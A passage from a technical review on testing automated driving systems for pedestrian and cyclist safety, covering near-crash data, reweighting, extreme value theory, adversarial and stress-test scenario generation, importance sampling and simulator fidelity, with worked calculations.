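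Recording more traffic helps, but slowly. de Gelder and colleagues note that a vehicle can drive millions of kilometres and still meet a scenario for the first time. StreetWise covers motorways better than cities, and its published example of uncertainty shrinking with more data involves adaptive cruise control behind other cars. Pooling recordings from several sources can make the estimates worse. If a developer adds 100 hours filmed outside schools to 900 hours of general driving, children will appear more often than they do in normal traffic, and the exposure estimate will be wrong unless the developer corrects for this.

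### Crashes made from near misses

Traffic researchers have long treated conflicts as a continuum from undisturbed passages through near misses to crashes. On this view, a crash is a near miss in which someone reacted half a second later. The alternative view is that crashes happen mostly in situations that seldom produce near misses, such as when a driver has fallen asleep and never reacts.

Olleja and colleagues, two of them at Chalmers University of Technology and one at the safety supplier Autoliv, compared near-crashes and everyday driving as sources for simulating rear-end crashes between cars. The experiment included no pedestrians or cyclists. The team took near-crashes from SHRP 2 and everyday motorway driving from highD, and removed the following driver's reaction. Once the car ahead was slowing at 1 m/s², the simulated following car kept its speed until the two collided. Of 211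 near-crashes, 131 were usable. From highD, the team used only cases in which the car ahead had braked at 2 m/s² or more with the other car at most five seconds behind, which gave 378 crashes.

They compared these artificial crashes with 134 reconstructed motorway crashes from GIDAS, then added automatic emergency braking to the following car in all three sets. A basic version braked just before braking could no longer prevent a crash. A second version waited longer if the driver could still comfortably steer around the car ahead, because drivers dislike unnecessary braking.

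| | Real crashes (GIDAS) | Made from near-crashes (SHRP 2) | Made from everyday driving (highD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of crashes | 134 | 131 | 378 |
| Initial speed difference of 10 km/h or less | 13% | 75% | 89% |
| Avoided by basic braking | 84% | 91% | 97% |
| Avoided by braking that allows for steering | 75% | 85% | 89% |

The artificial crashes were much milder than the real ones. In most of them, one car was following another at a similar speed. In more than half of the real crashes, the car ahead wasn't braking, and the other car approached much faster from behind, as happens at the end of a traffic jam. Everyday recordings contain few such approaches, and the experiment could not have used them because it selected cases in which the car ahead braked.

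Near-crashes matched real crashes better on timing. When the car ahead braked, the time from the start of braking to impact was similar in the SHRP 2 set and the real crashes, but much longer in the highD set. Basic braking failed to prevent 16% of the real crashes, 9% of those made from near-crashes and 3% of those made from everyday driving. With samples of this size, the difference between 16% and 9% could be partly chance, but that between 16% and 3% almost certainly isn't.

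Near-crashes look more useful when a developer only wants to know which of two designs is better. Switching from the basic design to the more patient one increased the number of remaining crashes by about half in the real set and by two thirds in the near-crash set. In the highD set, it almost quadrupled them, from 11 to 41. A developer relying on everyday driving would have chosen the right design for avoiding crashes but greatly overestimated its relative advantage.

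The article concludes that near-crashes may complement crash data if developers use them with great care. Olleja (2024), in *Towards More Reliable Pre-Crash Virtual Safety Assessment*, judges the same experiment more harshly and discourages generating crashes from either source in this way. One reason the thesis gives is that a sleeping driver is close to the worst case, so a more realistic driver, who glances away and then brakes late, would make the artificial crashes milder still and widen the gap.

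However, the three sets differed in more than whether a crash had occurred. GIDAS includes only crashes with a suspected injury, which excludes the mild ones. The SHRP 2 events came from American roads of all kinds, many of them slow, while the GIDAS crashes in the comparison came from German motorways. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these recordings are poor substitutes for these crashes, but it can't show how much of the difference arises because near misses differ from crashes.

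### Would pedestrian near misses do better?

The problem with severity may be smaller for pedestrians. In a rear-end crash, the impact speed is the difference between the two cars' speeds, which is small in ordinary traffic. When a car hits a pedestrian crossing at right angles, the impact speed is the car's full speed. If the driver in a near miss at 40 km/h had not braked, the car would have reached the pedestrian's path at 40 km/h, which is fast enough for a serious collision.

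Converting a near miss into an artificial crash is harder when it involves a pedestrian than when it is a rear-end conflict. In a rear-end near miss, the driver behind usually does all the avoiding, so an analyst knows whose reaction to remove. A pedestrian may stop, run or step back while the driver brakes. If the analyst removes only the driver's braking, a pedestrian who stopped at the kerb still stops there, and there is no crash. If the analyst removes both reactions, they have to invent the pedestrian's later movement. Timing also matters more. A pedestrian walking at 5 km/h crosses the 1.8 m width of a car in 1.3 seconds, so a small change in either road user's speed can turn an artificial crash into a clear miss.

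Close passes and crashes may also differ in cause. Some close passes happen because both people have seen each other and are content with a small gap. In a crash, at least one of them is more likely to have seen the other too late. If so, testing an ADS on recorded close passes would include many people who are watching the car and too few who aren't.

### Combining sources and reweighting the result

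A later Chalmers thesis, *Generation and Validation of Representative Pre-Crash Scenarios* (Wu, 2026), partly addresses this problem by combining SHRP 2, which has many mild crashes, with GIDAS and CISS, which have mostly severe ones. Detailed data were scarce even in these datasets. In CISS, only 113 of 1,125 rear-end crashes had recordings from both vehicles' event data recorders.

Wu described each crash with twelve numbers. Six describe the speed of the car ahead over time, four describe how the following driver behaves, and two give the following car's initial speed and the gap between the cars. None of the sources contained all twelve for a representative set of crashes. Wu therefore built two reference sets from the pooled data, weighted so that the severity of the crashes matched SHRP 2, and fitted probability distributions to them. Wu then drew new combinations of values from these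 distributions, simulated them, and kept 5,000 runs that ended in a crash after about five seconds. Because discarding the other runs distorts the mix of crashes, Wu weighted each synthetic crash so that the set again matched the reference data.

To illustrate the final step with invented numbers, suppose a developer has generated 1,000 pedestrian conflicts and has a trustworthy reference set of car speeds in real conflicts of this kind.

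| Speed of the car when the pedestrian steps out | Synthetic events | Share of reference set | Weight | Collisions the ADS avoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 km/h | 700 | 50% | 0.71 | 95% |
| 20–40 km/h | 250 | 35% | 1.4 | 80% |
| Over 40 km/h | 50 | 15% | 3 | 50% |

The weight is the share in the reference set divided by the share in the synthetic set, so for the fastest group it is 15% ÷ 5% = 3. Without weights, the ADS avoids 890 of the 1,000 collisions, or 89%. With weights, the figure is

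0.50 × 95% + 0.35 × 80% + 0.15 × 50% = 83%

The 50 fastest events account for 44% of the weighted failures, so anything odd about them has a large effect on the result. With no synthetic events over 40 km/h, calculating the weight for that speed range would have meant dividing by zero. Wu met this problem when pooling the real crashes, and solved it by sharing each reference value's weight among the most similar crashes available. This is sensible if a close match exists, but a child who walks straight across is a poor substitute for one who turns back, whatever the weight.

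With several parameters, the weights have to match several distributions at once. Wu used iterative proportional fitting, which adjusts the weights to match each parameter in turn and repeats the cycle until all of them fit. This method matches each parameter's own distribution but doesn't guarantee that the combinations are right. A set could have the correct number of running children and the correct number of blocked views, but too few children running out from behind something.

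A standard statistical test for differences between a synthetic dataset and a small reference set will often find none, simply because it has too little data. Wu proposes deciding in advance how large a difference would matter for the assessment. The synthetic set passes only if the likely range of the true difference, at 95% probability, lies entirely within that limit, so a lack of data makes it harder to pass.

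The thesis covers only rear-end crashes, because its data weren't reliable enough to model sideways motion or several road users at once. A pedestrian version would have to describe the person's path, any hesitation and what blocked the view, and it would need a reference set that records all three. CISS includes few pedestrian crashes, so much of that set would probably have to come from GIDAS.

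### Extrapolating from close passes to crashes

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that estimates how often events occur that are more extreme than most or all of the data, such as a flood higher than any on record. Traffic researchers apply it to measures of how close road users come to colliding. A common measure for pedestrians is post-encroachment time (PET), the time between one road user leaving the point where their paths cross and the other arriving there, with a PET of zero meaning a collision.

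In one version of the method, which *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) applies to time to collision, the analyst keeps only the conflicts beyond a threshold, fits a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution to them, and extends it to zero. For a threshold of u seconds, the chance that such a conflict is a crash is

(1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ describes how widely the values spread beyond the threshold, and the shape ξ describes how quickly the curve falls off. With u = 2 seconds and σ = 0.2 seconds, one conflict in 1,024 is a crash if ξ is 0.1. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes e^(−u/σ), which gives about one in 22,000. If ξ is −0.1, the curve ends exactly at zero and the model predicts no crashes. The three curves would look much the same over most of the recorded conflicts, so an analyst needs a lot of data to tell them apart.

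Anowar, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory-based real-time pedestrian crash prediction at intersections*, tried a related method at nine intersections in Dhaka, Bangladesh. The method divides time into blocks, here one traffic signal cycle each, and fits a curve to the most extreme values, one from each block. They filmed each intersection for two hours and found about 141,000 conflicts with a post-encroachment time under five seconds. Police had recorded 36 daytime pedestrian crashes at these intersections from 2016 to 2020.

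The usual calculation predicted too many crashes. Anowar and colleagues attribute this to habit, since pedestrians in Dhaka often accept gaps of two seconds or less and a close pass is therefore a weaker sign of danger. The choice of input may also have contributed. Their formula for the chance of a crash in one signal cycle is

1 − exp(−(1 − ξμ/σ)^(−1/ξ))

where μ locates the typical extreme value on a scale on which anything above zero is a crash. It ought to be negative, because a typical cycle has no crash. In the paper's simplest model μ is 2.3, and any positive μ gives a chance of at least 63%, or a crash every few minutes. The value is close to the average PET at these intersections, 2.2 to 2.5 seconds, which suggests that the model received average gaps instead of the closest ones with their sign reversed.

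To correct the overestimate, Anowar and colleagues subtracted the average risk across cycles, plus a margin, and counted only what was left. They report that this reduced the overestimate and gave crash predictions "with 93% confidence", though the 93% is not a percentage error. The correction assumes that routine risk-taking causes no crashes, which is hard to believe. Another city would need its own crash counts to check whether the adjustment worked there.

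Even a perfect method would be hard to confirm with these data. If crashes occur independently, a count of 36 is compatible with a true average from about 25 to 50. Most intersections had only three or four crashes, and a count of four is compatible with a true average from 1 to 10. The two hours of video per intersection, all from weekday peaks in good weather, also have to represent about 22,000 hours of daylight over five years.

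ADS fleets could widen the sample, because they record many streets at many times of day. *A Bayesian extreme value theory modelling framework to assess corridor-wide pedestrian safety* (Singh, Ali and Haque, 2024) uses automated vehicles' sensor data to estimate pedestrian crash risk along whole corridors, because studies with fixed cameras cover only scattered intersections. The result is still an estimate of crash frequency. As Olleja notes, extreme value studies have extrapolated how often crashes happen and how severe they are, but have not produced the second-by-second movements that a simulator needs. Such studies are more useful for the exposure part of the calculation than as a source of tests.

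### Missing people and missing crashes

Researchers can't watch millions of kilometres of video, so they rely on triggers to find near misses. In SHRP 2, software flagged harsh braking and unusual closeness to other vehicles, drivers could press a button, and trained staff reviewed the results. A driver looking at a phone who passes just behind a running child without noticing does not brake or press the button. Drivers in the reconstructed German pedestrian crashes braked only gently on average, so searching for hard braking favours near misses in which drivers behaved quite differently from those who crashed. Continuous recording avoids this bias but requires far more storage, and the software still has to recognise near misses without using the driver's reaction.

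Recordings also cover only the places and times someone chose to record. SHRP 2 recorded drivers at six US sites and ended before shared electric scooters appeared. Drone crews mostly work in daylight and dry weather, whereas most US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. Processing can also remove information about age, as when an object list labels both a six-year-old and an adult "pedestrian". A developer can fill some of these gaps by recording outside schools or at night, as long as the extra hours don't distort the exposure estimates.

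The shortage of real pedestrian crashes is harder to fix. At the national injury rate, drivers would injure only about one pedestrian over the whole distance driven in SHRP 2. Even if the true number were several times higher because the police missed some injuries, it would be too small to repeat the Chalmers comparison for pedestrians within a single dataset. Researchers would instead have to compare pedestrian near misses from one source with reconstructed crashes from another, and match them much more closely for speed, road type and country than the rear-end experiment did.

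## What do searches for failures find, and how likely are those failures?

Adversarial search lets developers generate rare pedestrian conflicts instead of waiting to film them. An algorithm chooses how other road users behave so that the tested system fails. It can produce thousands of collisions, including some kinds that appear in no crash file or recording. Many are useless because hardly anyone would behave that way or because no driver could have avoided the collision. The search also doesn't show how often these situations occur in real traffic.

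### Searching for the closest approach

For a pedestrian test, the algorithm picks a set of parameters x, which fixes where the pedestrian starts, how fast they move and what path they take. The simulator runs the test, and the algorithm scores it by how close the two road users came:

f(x) = smallest distance between car and pedestrian at any moment of the run

The search looks for the scenario settings that minimise the distance between the vehicle and the pedestrian or cyclist. The automated driving system is too complicated for anyone to write down how that distance depends on the settings, so the algorithm tries some values, keeps those that came closest to a collision, and varies them. This usually takes fewer runs than random sampling because a near miss is a better starting point for the next attempt, as a pass at 0.5 m is compared with one at 5 m. Some searches minimise time to collision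 instead, so that a person standing beside a parked car doesn't score as a near miss.

This objective does not favour useful failures. In the first section's example, a child runs out at 8 km/h, 1.5 m to the side of a car travelling at 36 km/h. The car could stop when the child came into view 12 m ahead, but a search that can change this distance might arrive at 3 m. The child then needs 0.7 seconds to reach the car's path. By that time the front of the car has passed, and the child runs into its side. The smallest distance between them is zero, the best possible score, but no braking could have prevented the collision.

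Limits on running speed and acceleration don't stop a search from finding failures in which a pedestrian walks into the side of a car, because people can do this, though they rarely do. *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (Pu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator called Suicidal Pedestrian, which rewards a simulated pedestrian for hitting cars.

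### The most probable path to a collision

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable path to a failure. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, demonstrated it on an aircraft collision avoidance system, where the failure was a near mid-air collision. The method needs a model that gives the probability of each action a road user might take. The probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so its logarithm is a sum:

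log P(path) = log p(a₁) + log p(a₂) + … + log p(aₙ)

A sum suits reinforcement learning because the algorithm learns by trial and error which actions give the largest total reward. Each unlikely action adds a penalty, so the algorithm learns to reach a collision with the smallest total penalty.

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a crosswalk. A simulated car approached at up to 25 mph while the algorithm controlled the accelerations of one or two pedestrians. It also controlled the errors in the car's measurements of where they were and how fast they moved. The rewards were:

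| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| The car hits a pedestrian | 0 |
| A time step passes without a collision | −log(1 + M) |
| Time runs out without a collision | −10,000 − 1,000 × distance from the car to the nearest pedestrian |

M is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how many standard deviations an action lies from the expected one, across several dimensions at once. The expected pedestrian keeps walking at the same speed and in the same direction. The large penalty makes a collision the overriding aim, and the term for distance from the car draws early attempts towards it.

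Koren and colleagues found collisions with both of the learning methods they tried. Deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network to choose the actions, found likelier collisions than a tree search did and used fewer simulator steps. However, the car was easy to make crash because it ignored anyone who was not yet in the road. They chose an unsafe driver on purpose, so the experiment is evidence that the method can find a known flaw, but we can learn little from it about real automated driving systems.

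"Most probable" also depends on the model of the pedestrian, and here the team set its spread by hand to make people cross the road with a little sideways movement. The reward is only a rough stand-in for probability as well. In a Gaussian model like theirs, the log probability of an action falls with the square of M. Compare a pedestrian who makes a single lurch of 10 standard deviations with one who makes ten small adjustments of one standard deviation each, and who otherwise both walk exactly as expected:

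| Cost of the path | One lurch | Ten small adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian model, M²/2 per step | 50 | 5 |
| Koren and colleagues, log(1 + M) per step | 2.4 | 6.9 |

The lurch is far less likely in the Gaussian model, but the reward penalises it less. A search with this reward may therefore favour sudden, violent movements that are almost impossible under the pedestrian model.

The crosswalk method also needed a separate search for every starting position. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, addressed this with a new solver, since pedestrians who start in similar places are likely to expose similar failures.

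Searching for probable paths still doesn't guarantee useful ones. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found that adaptive stress testing tended to return collisions that the car could not avoid, and to repeat the same kind. In the usual result of a test with two cars and two pedestrians, the leading car stopped well short of the crosswalk and a pedestrian then walked up to the car.

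Corso and colleagues changed the search's reward in two ways. To find failures that were the car's fault, they used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules about safe distances and how to respond when they are too short. A collision counted only if the car had broken the rules for more than a chosen fraction of the run. They drew 1,000 action sequences from a search with the original reward and 1,000 from a search with the new one. With the original reward, the car was blameless in most collisions, as when a pedestrian walked into its side while it drove past. With the new reward, the car had broken the rules at some point in every collision, and in most of them for over a quarter of the run. In one, sensor errors caused it to drive straight into a pedestrian without stopping. To reduce repetition, they also added a separate reward for paths that differed from those already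 found.

The filter can discard collisions caused by earlier driving mistakes, because its rules cover only how the car responds once a collision is imminent. If a car drove too fast past a school and then braked perfectly but still hit someone, the search would discard the collision. NHTSA is investigating this kind of failure in Santa Monica.

### Adversaries trained on real traffic

Recorded traffic can replace the hand-set model of behaviour. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a plausible movement remains. They then used reinforcement learning to steer the generated movements towards collisions with the tested system. Their generator, CARS, rewards a sustained approach, which tends to leave a driver time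 to react.

The most useful part of the study is its check of what such generators find. Xiao and colleagues replayed each collision with the adversary moving as before, but replaced the tested system with a model of a careful, competent driver. If the driver model avoided the collision, they attributed the collision to the tested system. They also measured how much of the adversary's movement exceeded limits on acceleration and on how quickly acceleration changed.

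| Generator | Collisions the careful driver avoided | Time steps with infeasible movement |
|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7% | 36% |
| Rule-based interception | 21% | 73% |
| SafeSim | 45% | 13% |
| CARS | 89% | 0.04% |

By this standard, about 93% of the collisions from STRIVE are not evidence against the tested system. A failure count alone is therefore nearly meaningless, and comparing two generators by how many collisions they cause could easily favour the worse one.

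The exact shares depend on how the careful driver is modelled. With two other models, the share for CARS was 80% and 97%. The study included only vehicles, and the careful driver could only brake along a fixed path. The share fell to 58% at roundabouts, where vehicles meet at an angle. Pedestrians mostly cross at an angle too, so I would not assume that the 89% applies to them.

Pu and colleagues trained a simulated pedestrian and a simulated car together, starting with 336 real conflicts between pedestrians and turning cars from drone recordings. In each conflict, the time to collision, measured along curved paths, fell below five seconds. The two agents first learned to reproduce the evasive actions of the recorded pedestrians and drivers. They then practised in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with a penalty for colliding and a reward for reaching their destinations. The team used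 the trained agents to generate 198,157 conflicts at two simulated intersections.

The generated conflicts closely resemble the real ones. The median shortest time to collision was 2.01 seconds in both. Pu and colleagues also asked 51 people with a background in transport to rate the realism of bird's-eye videos showing real conflicts, generated conflicts and CARLA's standard behaviour. After they excluded seven raters for inattentive or biased scoring, the real and generated conflicts differed by only 0.01 points on a five-point scale. CARLA's standard behaviour scored about 1.6 points lower.

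Both agents try to avoid the collision, so they are not adversaries. The car is also a trained agent, so the dataset does not test an ADS. A developer could have an ADS drive the car and keep the trained pedestrian, who would react to it, unlike a pedestrian in a replayed recording. This would improve testing of ordinary right-turn conflicts.

Generating conflicts with trained agents helps less with rare behaviour. Training results barely improved beyond 200 conflicts, which Pu and colleagues explain by how alike the conflicts were. They conclude that 336 were enough. That may well be true for that kind of conflict, but the training data probably didn't include rare behaviour such as a child turning back for a shoe. The number of generated conflicts also doesn't show how often conflicts occur on real roads, because the team drew pedestrians' speeds at random between 1 and 4 m/s and ran each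 of eight scenarios until it produced at least 20,000 usable conflicts.

### Threats written by language models

A language model can suggest situations that are missing from any one dataset, because it has read descriptions of a great many. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a generator called ScenGE on this idea. It works roughly as follows:

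1. A user describes a harmless scene, such as a car driving straight along a street.
2. Software retrieves relevant entries from a collection of 27 driving regulations, 100 questions from driving tests and 14 common crash patterns.
3. The language model adds one dangerous road user, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck, and writes the scenario as code that CARLA can run.
4. A second algorithm selects four of ten background vehicles and adjusts their paths so that they block the car's view of the danger and its room to escape.

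Liu and colleagues generated 800 scenarios with each of six methods, including ScenGE, and ran them on three research driving systems trained by reinforcement learning. The systems collided in 82% of the ScenGE scenarios, compared with an average of 50% for the other five methods and 75% for the best of those, ChatScene. The article's headline improvement of 31.96% is the difference in percentage points between ScenGE and that average. The article does not separate the results by type of road user, so ScenGE's advantage in pedestrian scenarios is unknown.

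A collision rate of 82% depends partly on the systems under test. When Liu and colleagues tried their scenarios on LMDrive, which drives with the help of a vision-language model, its driving score fell only from 87.7 to 80.4. Driving score and collision rate are different measures, but LMDrive clearly did not fail most of the time.

The team also staged two of the scenarios with a real automated vehicle on a closed road, 15 times each. The vehicle failed to react in time to a pedestrian emerging from behind an obstruction in 11 runs, and to an accelerating scooter during a left turn in 9 runs. This is good evidence that at least some of the simulated failures are physically possible. But with only 15 runs, the true failure rate in the pedestrian scenario could be anywhere from about 45% to 92%, and the team did not test human drivers for comparison. Thirty licensed drivers who watched videos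 of the scenarios rated them 4.8 out of 5 for plausibility, but people can find an event plausible whether it is common or rare.

Language models can also turn crash reports into simulations, which would help with the gaps in crash records. A difficulty is that the model may replace details in the report with what it considers typical. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SG-CADVLM*, counter this by calculating the probability of each next word with and without the report, and favouring words that the report makes more likely:

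adjusted probability ∝ p(with report) × (p(with report) ÷ p(without report))^α

Suppose the report describes a road with two lanes, but the model tends to predict three. With the report, the model gives "two" a probability of 50%, "three" 40% and "four" 10%. Without the report, the probabilities are 20%, 60% and 20%. With α = 1, the adjustment raises the probability of "two" from 50% to 80%.

Zhao and colleagues report that 88% of their scenarios were critical or high-risk, against 31% for a baseline. The scenarios consist of roads and vehicle movements, so the result doesn't cover pedestrians. The measure also reflects how dangerous a scenario is, not how accurately it reproduces the original crash. If that crash followed a small mistake at low speed, a faithful reconstruction might score worse than an exaggerated one.

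### Turning failures into a rate

None of these generators gives the probability of a collision. Even the most probable path that adaptive stress testing finds is only one path, and a thousand slightly less probable paths may together account for far more collisions.

The straightforward way to measure the rate is to draw encounters as they occur in traffic, simulate them and count the collisions. If the true probability of a collision is p, the number of runs needed for a margin of 10% either way at 95% confidence is

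n = 1.96² × (1 − p) ÷ (0.1² × p)

If p is one in a million encounters, n is about 384 million runs. At one second per run, one computer would need 12 years and would spend almost all of that time simulating encounters in which nothing happens.

Importance sampling saves most of this work by overrepresenting dangerous behaviour in the tests and weighting the results to compensate. If p(x) is the probability of behaviour x in real traffic and q(x) is its probability in the tests, then

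weight(x) = p(x) ÷ q(x)

estimated collision probability = (1/n) × Σ weight(xᵢ) × cᵢ

where cᵢ is 1 if run i ends in a collision and 0 if not. Suppose that in one encounter in 10,000 a pedestrian steps out suddenly at close range, that the ADS hits one in 100 of these people, and that it never hits anyone else. The true probability is again one in a million. The developer makes half of all tests sudden step-outs:

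| | Sudden step-out | All other behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real encounters, p(x) | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| Share of tests, q(x) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight | 0.0002 | 2.0 |
| Chance of a collision | 1 in 100 | 0 |

One test in 200 now ends in a collision, and each collision counts as 0.0002 of a collision. Reaching the same margin of error takes about 76,000 runs, about 5,000 times fewer than before. Both methods need around 380 collisions to reach that margin, but importance sampling produces them in far fewer runs.

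The result depends on knowing how often people step out. If the true figure is one encounter in 2,000, the real collision rate is five times the estimate, and running more simulations will not reveal the error. The 10% margin covers only chance variation between runs.

Importance sampling can also give a misleading estimate if the developer has misjudged what is dangerous. Suppose the ADS also hits one in a million of the pedestrians who behave normally, perhaps because it misreads someone pushing a bicycle. This doubles the true rate to two in a million. But only 38,000 of the 76,000 tests involve normal behaviour, so there is a 96% chance that none of them produces such a collision. The developer would then report about half the true rate, with an apparently small margin of error. If one such collision did occur, its weight of 2 would raise the estimate to about 13 times the true rate.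 A sensible precaution is to keep a good share of normal encounters in the tests and to investigate even a single heavily weighted collision.

Real encounters last many steps, and the weight of a run is the product of p ÷ q across all of them. If the algorithm changes the pedestrian's behaviour a little at every step, these products vary enormously and a few runs dominate the estimate. Leaving behaviour natural for most of the run works better, with changes only at the moments that decide whether there is a collision.

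Dense reinforcement learning, which Feng and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2023, trains a model to do this. According to Zhao and colleagues, the training uses only safety-critical moments, but the final estimate remains unbiased. Feng and colleagues reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The simulated road users were other vehicles, so the figure is not direct evidence about pedestrians. The mathematics would work for pedestrians too, but only with a behaviour model that gives the probability that someone at the kerb will step out, hesitate or turn back.

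### Synthetic collisions next to real ones

One way to check whether search results reflect real risk is to compare them with reported collisions. *Synthetic vs. Real* (Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi, 2025) compared 1,049 collisions from DeepScenario, a public dataset of simulated scenarios, with 282 collisions that companies testing automated vehicles had reported to California. DeepScenario used random sampling, a simple step-by-step search and reinforcement learning to find collisions involving Apollo, an open-source ADS, on simulated San Francisco roads. The comparison covered weather, lighting, road surface, road condition and type of collision.

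| Share of collisions | Real | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| In rain | 5% | 49% |
| In daylight | 63% | 50% |
| On a wet road | 6% | 49% |
| With roadworks, potholes or other unusual road conditions | 3% | 0% |
| Rear-end | 63% | 41% |
| With a pedestrian | 0.4% | 10% |

The even split between rain and dry weather comes from DeepScenario's settings, which used each about equally often. The 0.4% for pedestrians in the California data represents one real collision, compared with 106 in the synthetic set. Even allowing for chance, the true share in California is unlikely to be above 2%. A developer who treated the synthetic shares as real-world frequencies would greatly overestimate the pedestrian share of the risk. The synthetic set contains no cyclists because the generator didn't include them, and weighting the scenarios can't correct for that.

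Song and colleagues also compared individual scenarios. After removing duplicates, they had 24 synthetic and 40 real combinations of the five attributes, and 17 of the synthetic combinations exactly matched a real one. They conclude that the synthetic collisions are similar to real ones despite the different frequencies. This is weak evidence of realism, because two collisions can match on all five attributes even if the pedestrians move in completely different ways. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked data on how the vehicles moved and on the conditions in which the companies had tested.

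Some of the differences are not faults of the search. DeepScenario found collisions with pedestrians in rain and after dark, neither of which appeared in the California reports. Those reports included only one pedestrian collision, so the absence offers little reassurance. An engineer would want to examine these failures even without knowing how often they occur.

Before acting on the failures a search finds, an engineer would have to check that the simulator didn't cause them. DeepScenario's first author told Song and colleagues that the simulator sometimes threw vehicles into the air after a collision and that its weather changed instantly. Song and colleagues recommend running scenarios in several simulators, since a collision that occurs in only one may be an artefact of that simulator.

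Lee's differential version of adaptive stress testing searches for events in which one system fails and another does not. When a new release replaces the one that a developer has searched for failures, the developer could use this method to find simulated pedestrians that the old release would have avoided but the new one hits. Such a case is worth fixing however rarely it arises, provided that a real person could behave that way.

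## How closely can a simulator reproduce a pedestrian or a cyclist?

Fidelity is how closely a simulated test's result matches that of the same test in the physical world. For a pedestrian test, it depends on how the person moves, what the sensors receive, and how the car brakes and steers. A simulated pedestrian can move in a humanly possible way and still make a poor test, because a real person might have stepped back as the car approached, or because the simulated one might look so unlike a person that the camera software reacts late.

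A low-fidelity simulator can create "false confidence", when it is easier than the street and hides a failure, or "false alarms", when it produces failures that would not happen on a road. These terms come from *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality. Only 12 of those studies deal with the realism of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, compared with 50 on the realism of other traffic. Much of the evidence below is therefore limited or comes from studies of cars.

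### Recorded people never react

The simplest way to get human behaviour into a simulator is to replay a recording, but recorded people can't react when new software drives the car differently. If the safety driver in the recording waited for a pedestrian to cross and the new software drives on, the recorded pedestrian still walks out in front of the car.

Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *Fractional Collisions*, a study at Nuro, a US developer of automated driving systems. They replayed 250,000 miles of sensor recordings with new software controlling the car and found 376 conflicts initiated by other road users. They explain that such conflicts are more common in replay than on the road because the simulated car is no longer where the recorded car was, so other road users look unrealistically aggressive.

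Replay can also hide failures. A pedestrian who stopped for the recorded car will stop again in the simulation, even if the car running the new software arrives two seconds later and a real person would have started to cross. Replay is most trustworthy for people who haven't noticed the car. A child who runs out from behind a van without looking moves the same way whatever the car does, at least until the last moment.

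### People as particles

A simulator can instead give each pedestrian rules, such as stopping when a car comes within a set distance. Social-force models replace these thresholds with smooth pushes and pulls. *A Configurable Simulation Framework for Safety Assessment of Vulnerable Road Users* (2025) treats each person as a point whose acceleration is the total force on it divided by its mass. A common form of the idea, for someone walking towards the path of a car, is

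acceleration = (v₀ − v)/τ − A × e^(−d/B)

The first term pulls the walker's speed v back towards a preferred speed v₀ over a time of about τ. The second pushes the walker away from a car at distance d, with a strength A and a range B. If the distance stayed the same, the walker would settle at a speed of

v = v₀ − τ × A × e^(−d/B)

With illustrative values of v₀ = 1.4 m/s, τ = 0.5 s, A = 10 m/s² and B = 2 m, the pedestrian walks at almost full speed when the car is 10 m away. The pedestrian slows to 1.0 m/s at 5 m and 0.3 m/s at 3 m, and backs away at 2 m.

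This is a reasonable model of a pedestrian who is watching the car. But the force acts on everyone, so a simulated child chasing a ball also slows down for a car that a real child would not have noticed. This makes the test easier for the ADS than the real street would be, which creates false confidence. A developer can switch the force off for some pedestrians, but needs to know what share of real pedestrians aren't watching the car.

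Cyclists fit the point model less well. The model allows right-angle turns, but a real cyclist has to lean to turn. At speed v and lean angle θ, the tightest turn has a radius of v²/(g × tan θ), which is about 4.9 m at 15 km/h and 20 degrees. An adversarial search that controls a point-like cyclist can therefore find collisions that require an impossible swerve. The model also cannot represent a rider who wobbles or falls.

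### Learning to step back

Learned agents get their reactions from data. The simulated pedestrian of Pu and colleagues, trained on drone recordings of conflicts with turning cars, is one of the few built for close encounters. At each step, a neural network takes in the recent speeds and distances of both road users and chooses the pedestrian's acceleration a. The basic update is

new speed = old speed + a × Δt

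in each of two directions, with a time step Δt of 0.1 seconds in the recorded data. The rule that Pu and colleagues give for CARLA, the simulator in which the agents later practised, adds only half of a × Δt. With this rule, a pedestrian for whom the network chooses 2 m/s² gains 1 m/s in a second instead of 2. The practice in CARLA may have taught the network to compensate, but a model's reactions can clearly depend on details of the simulator around it.

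Pu and colleagues tested their model on 67 of their 336 real conflicts, which they had kept out of the training data. Its average position error was 7.2 cm, compared with 40 cm for the best of three established trajectory predictors. The error was already 7.8 cm before any training in CARLA, so nearly all of the accuracy came from the recorded conflicts.

They also checked when pedestrians give way, which is more informative about behaviour than position error. In both the real and generated conflicts, over 80% of pedestrians gave way if they were almost stationary (0.5 m/s or less) and the car was 3–5 m away. Fewer than 20% did so if they were walking faster than 1.5 m/s and the car was over 13 m away. The two patterns look very similar, but there were only 336 real conflicts, or about nine for each of the 36 combinations of speed and distance if divided evenly. If four of nine pedestrians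 gave way, the true share could be anywhere from about 14% to 79%.

### What a realism score leaves out

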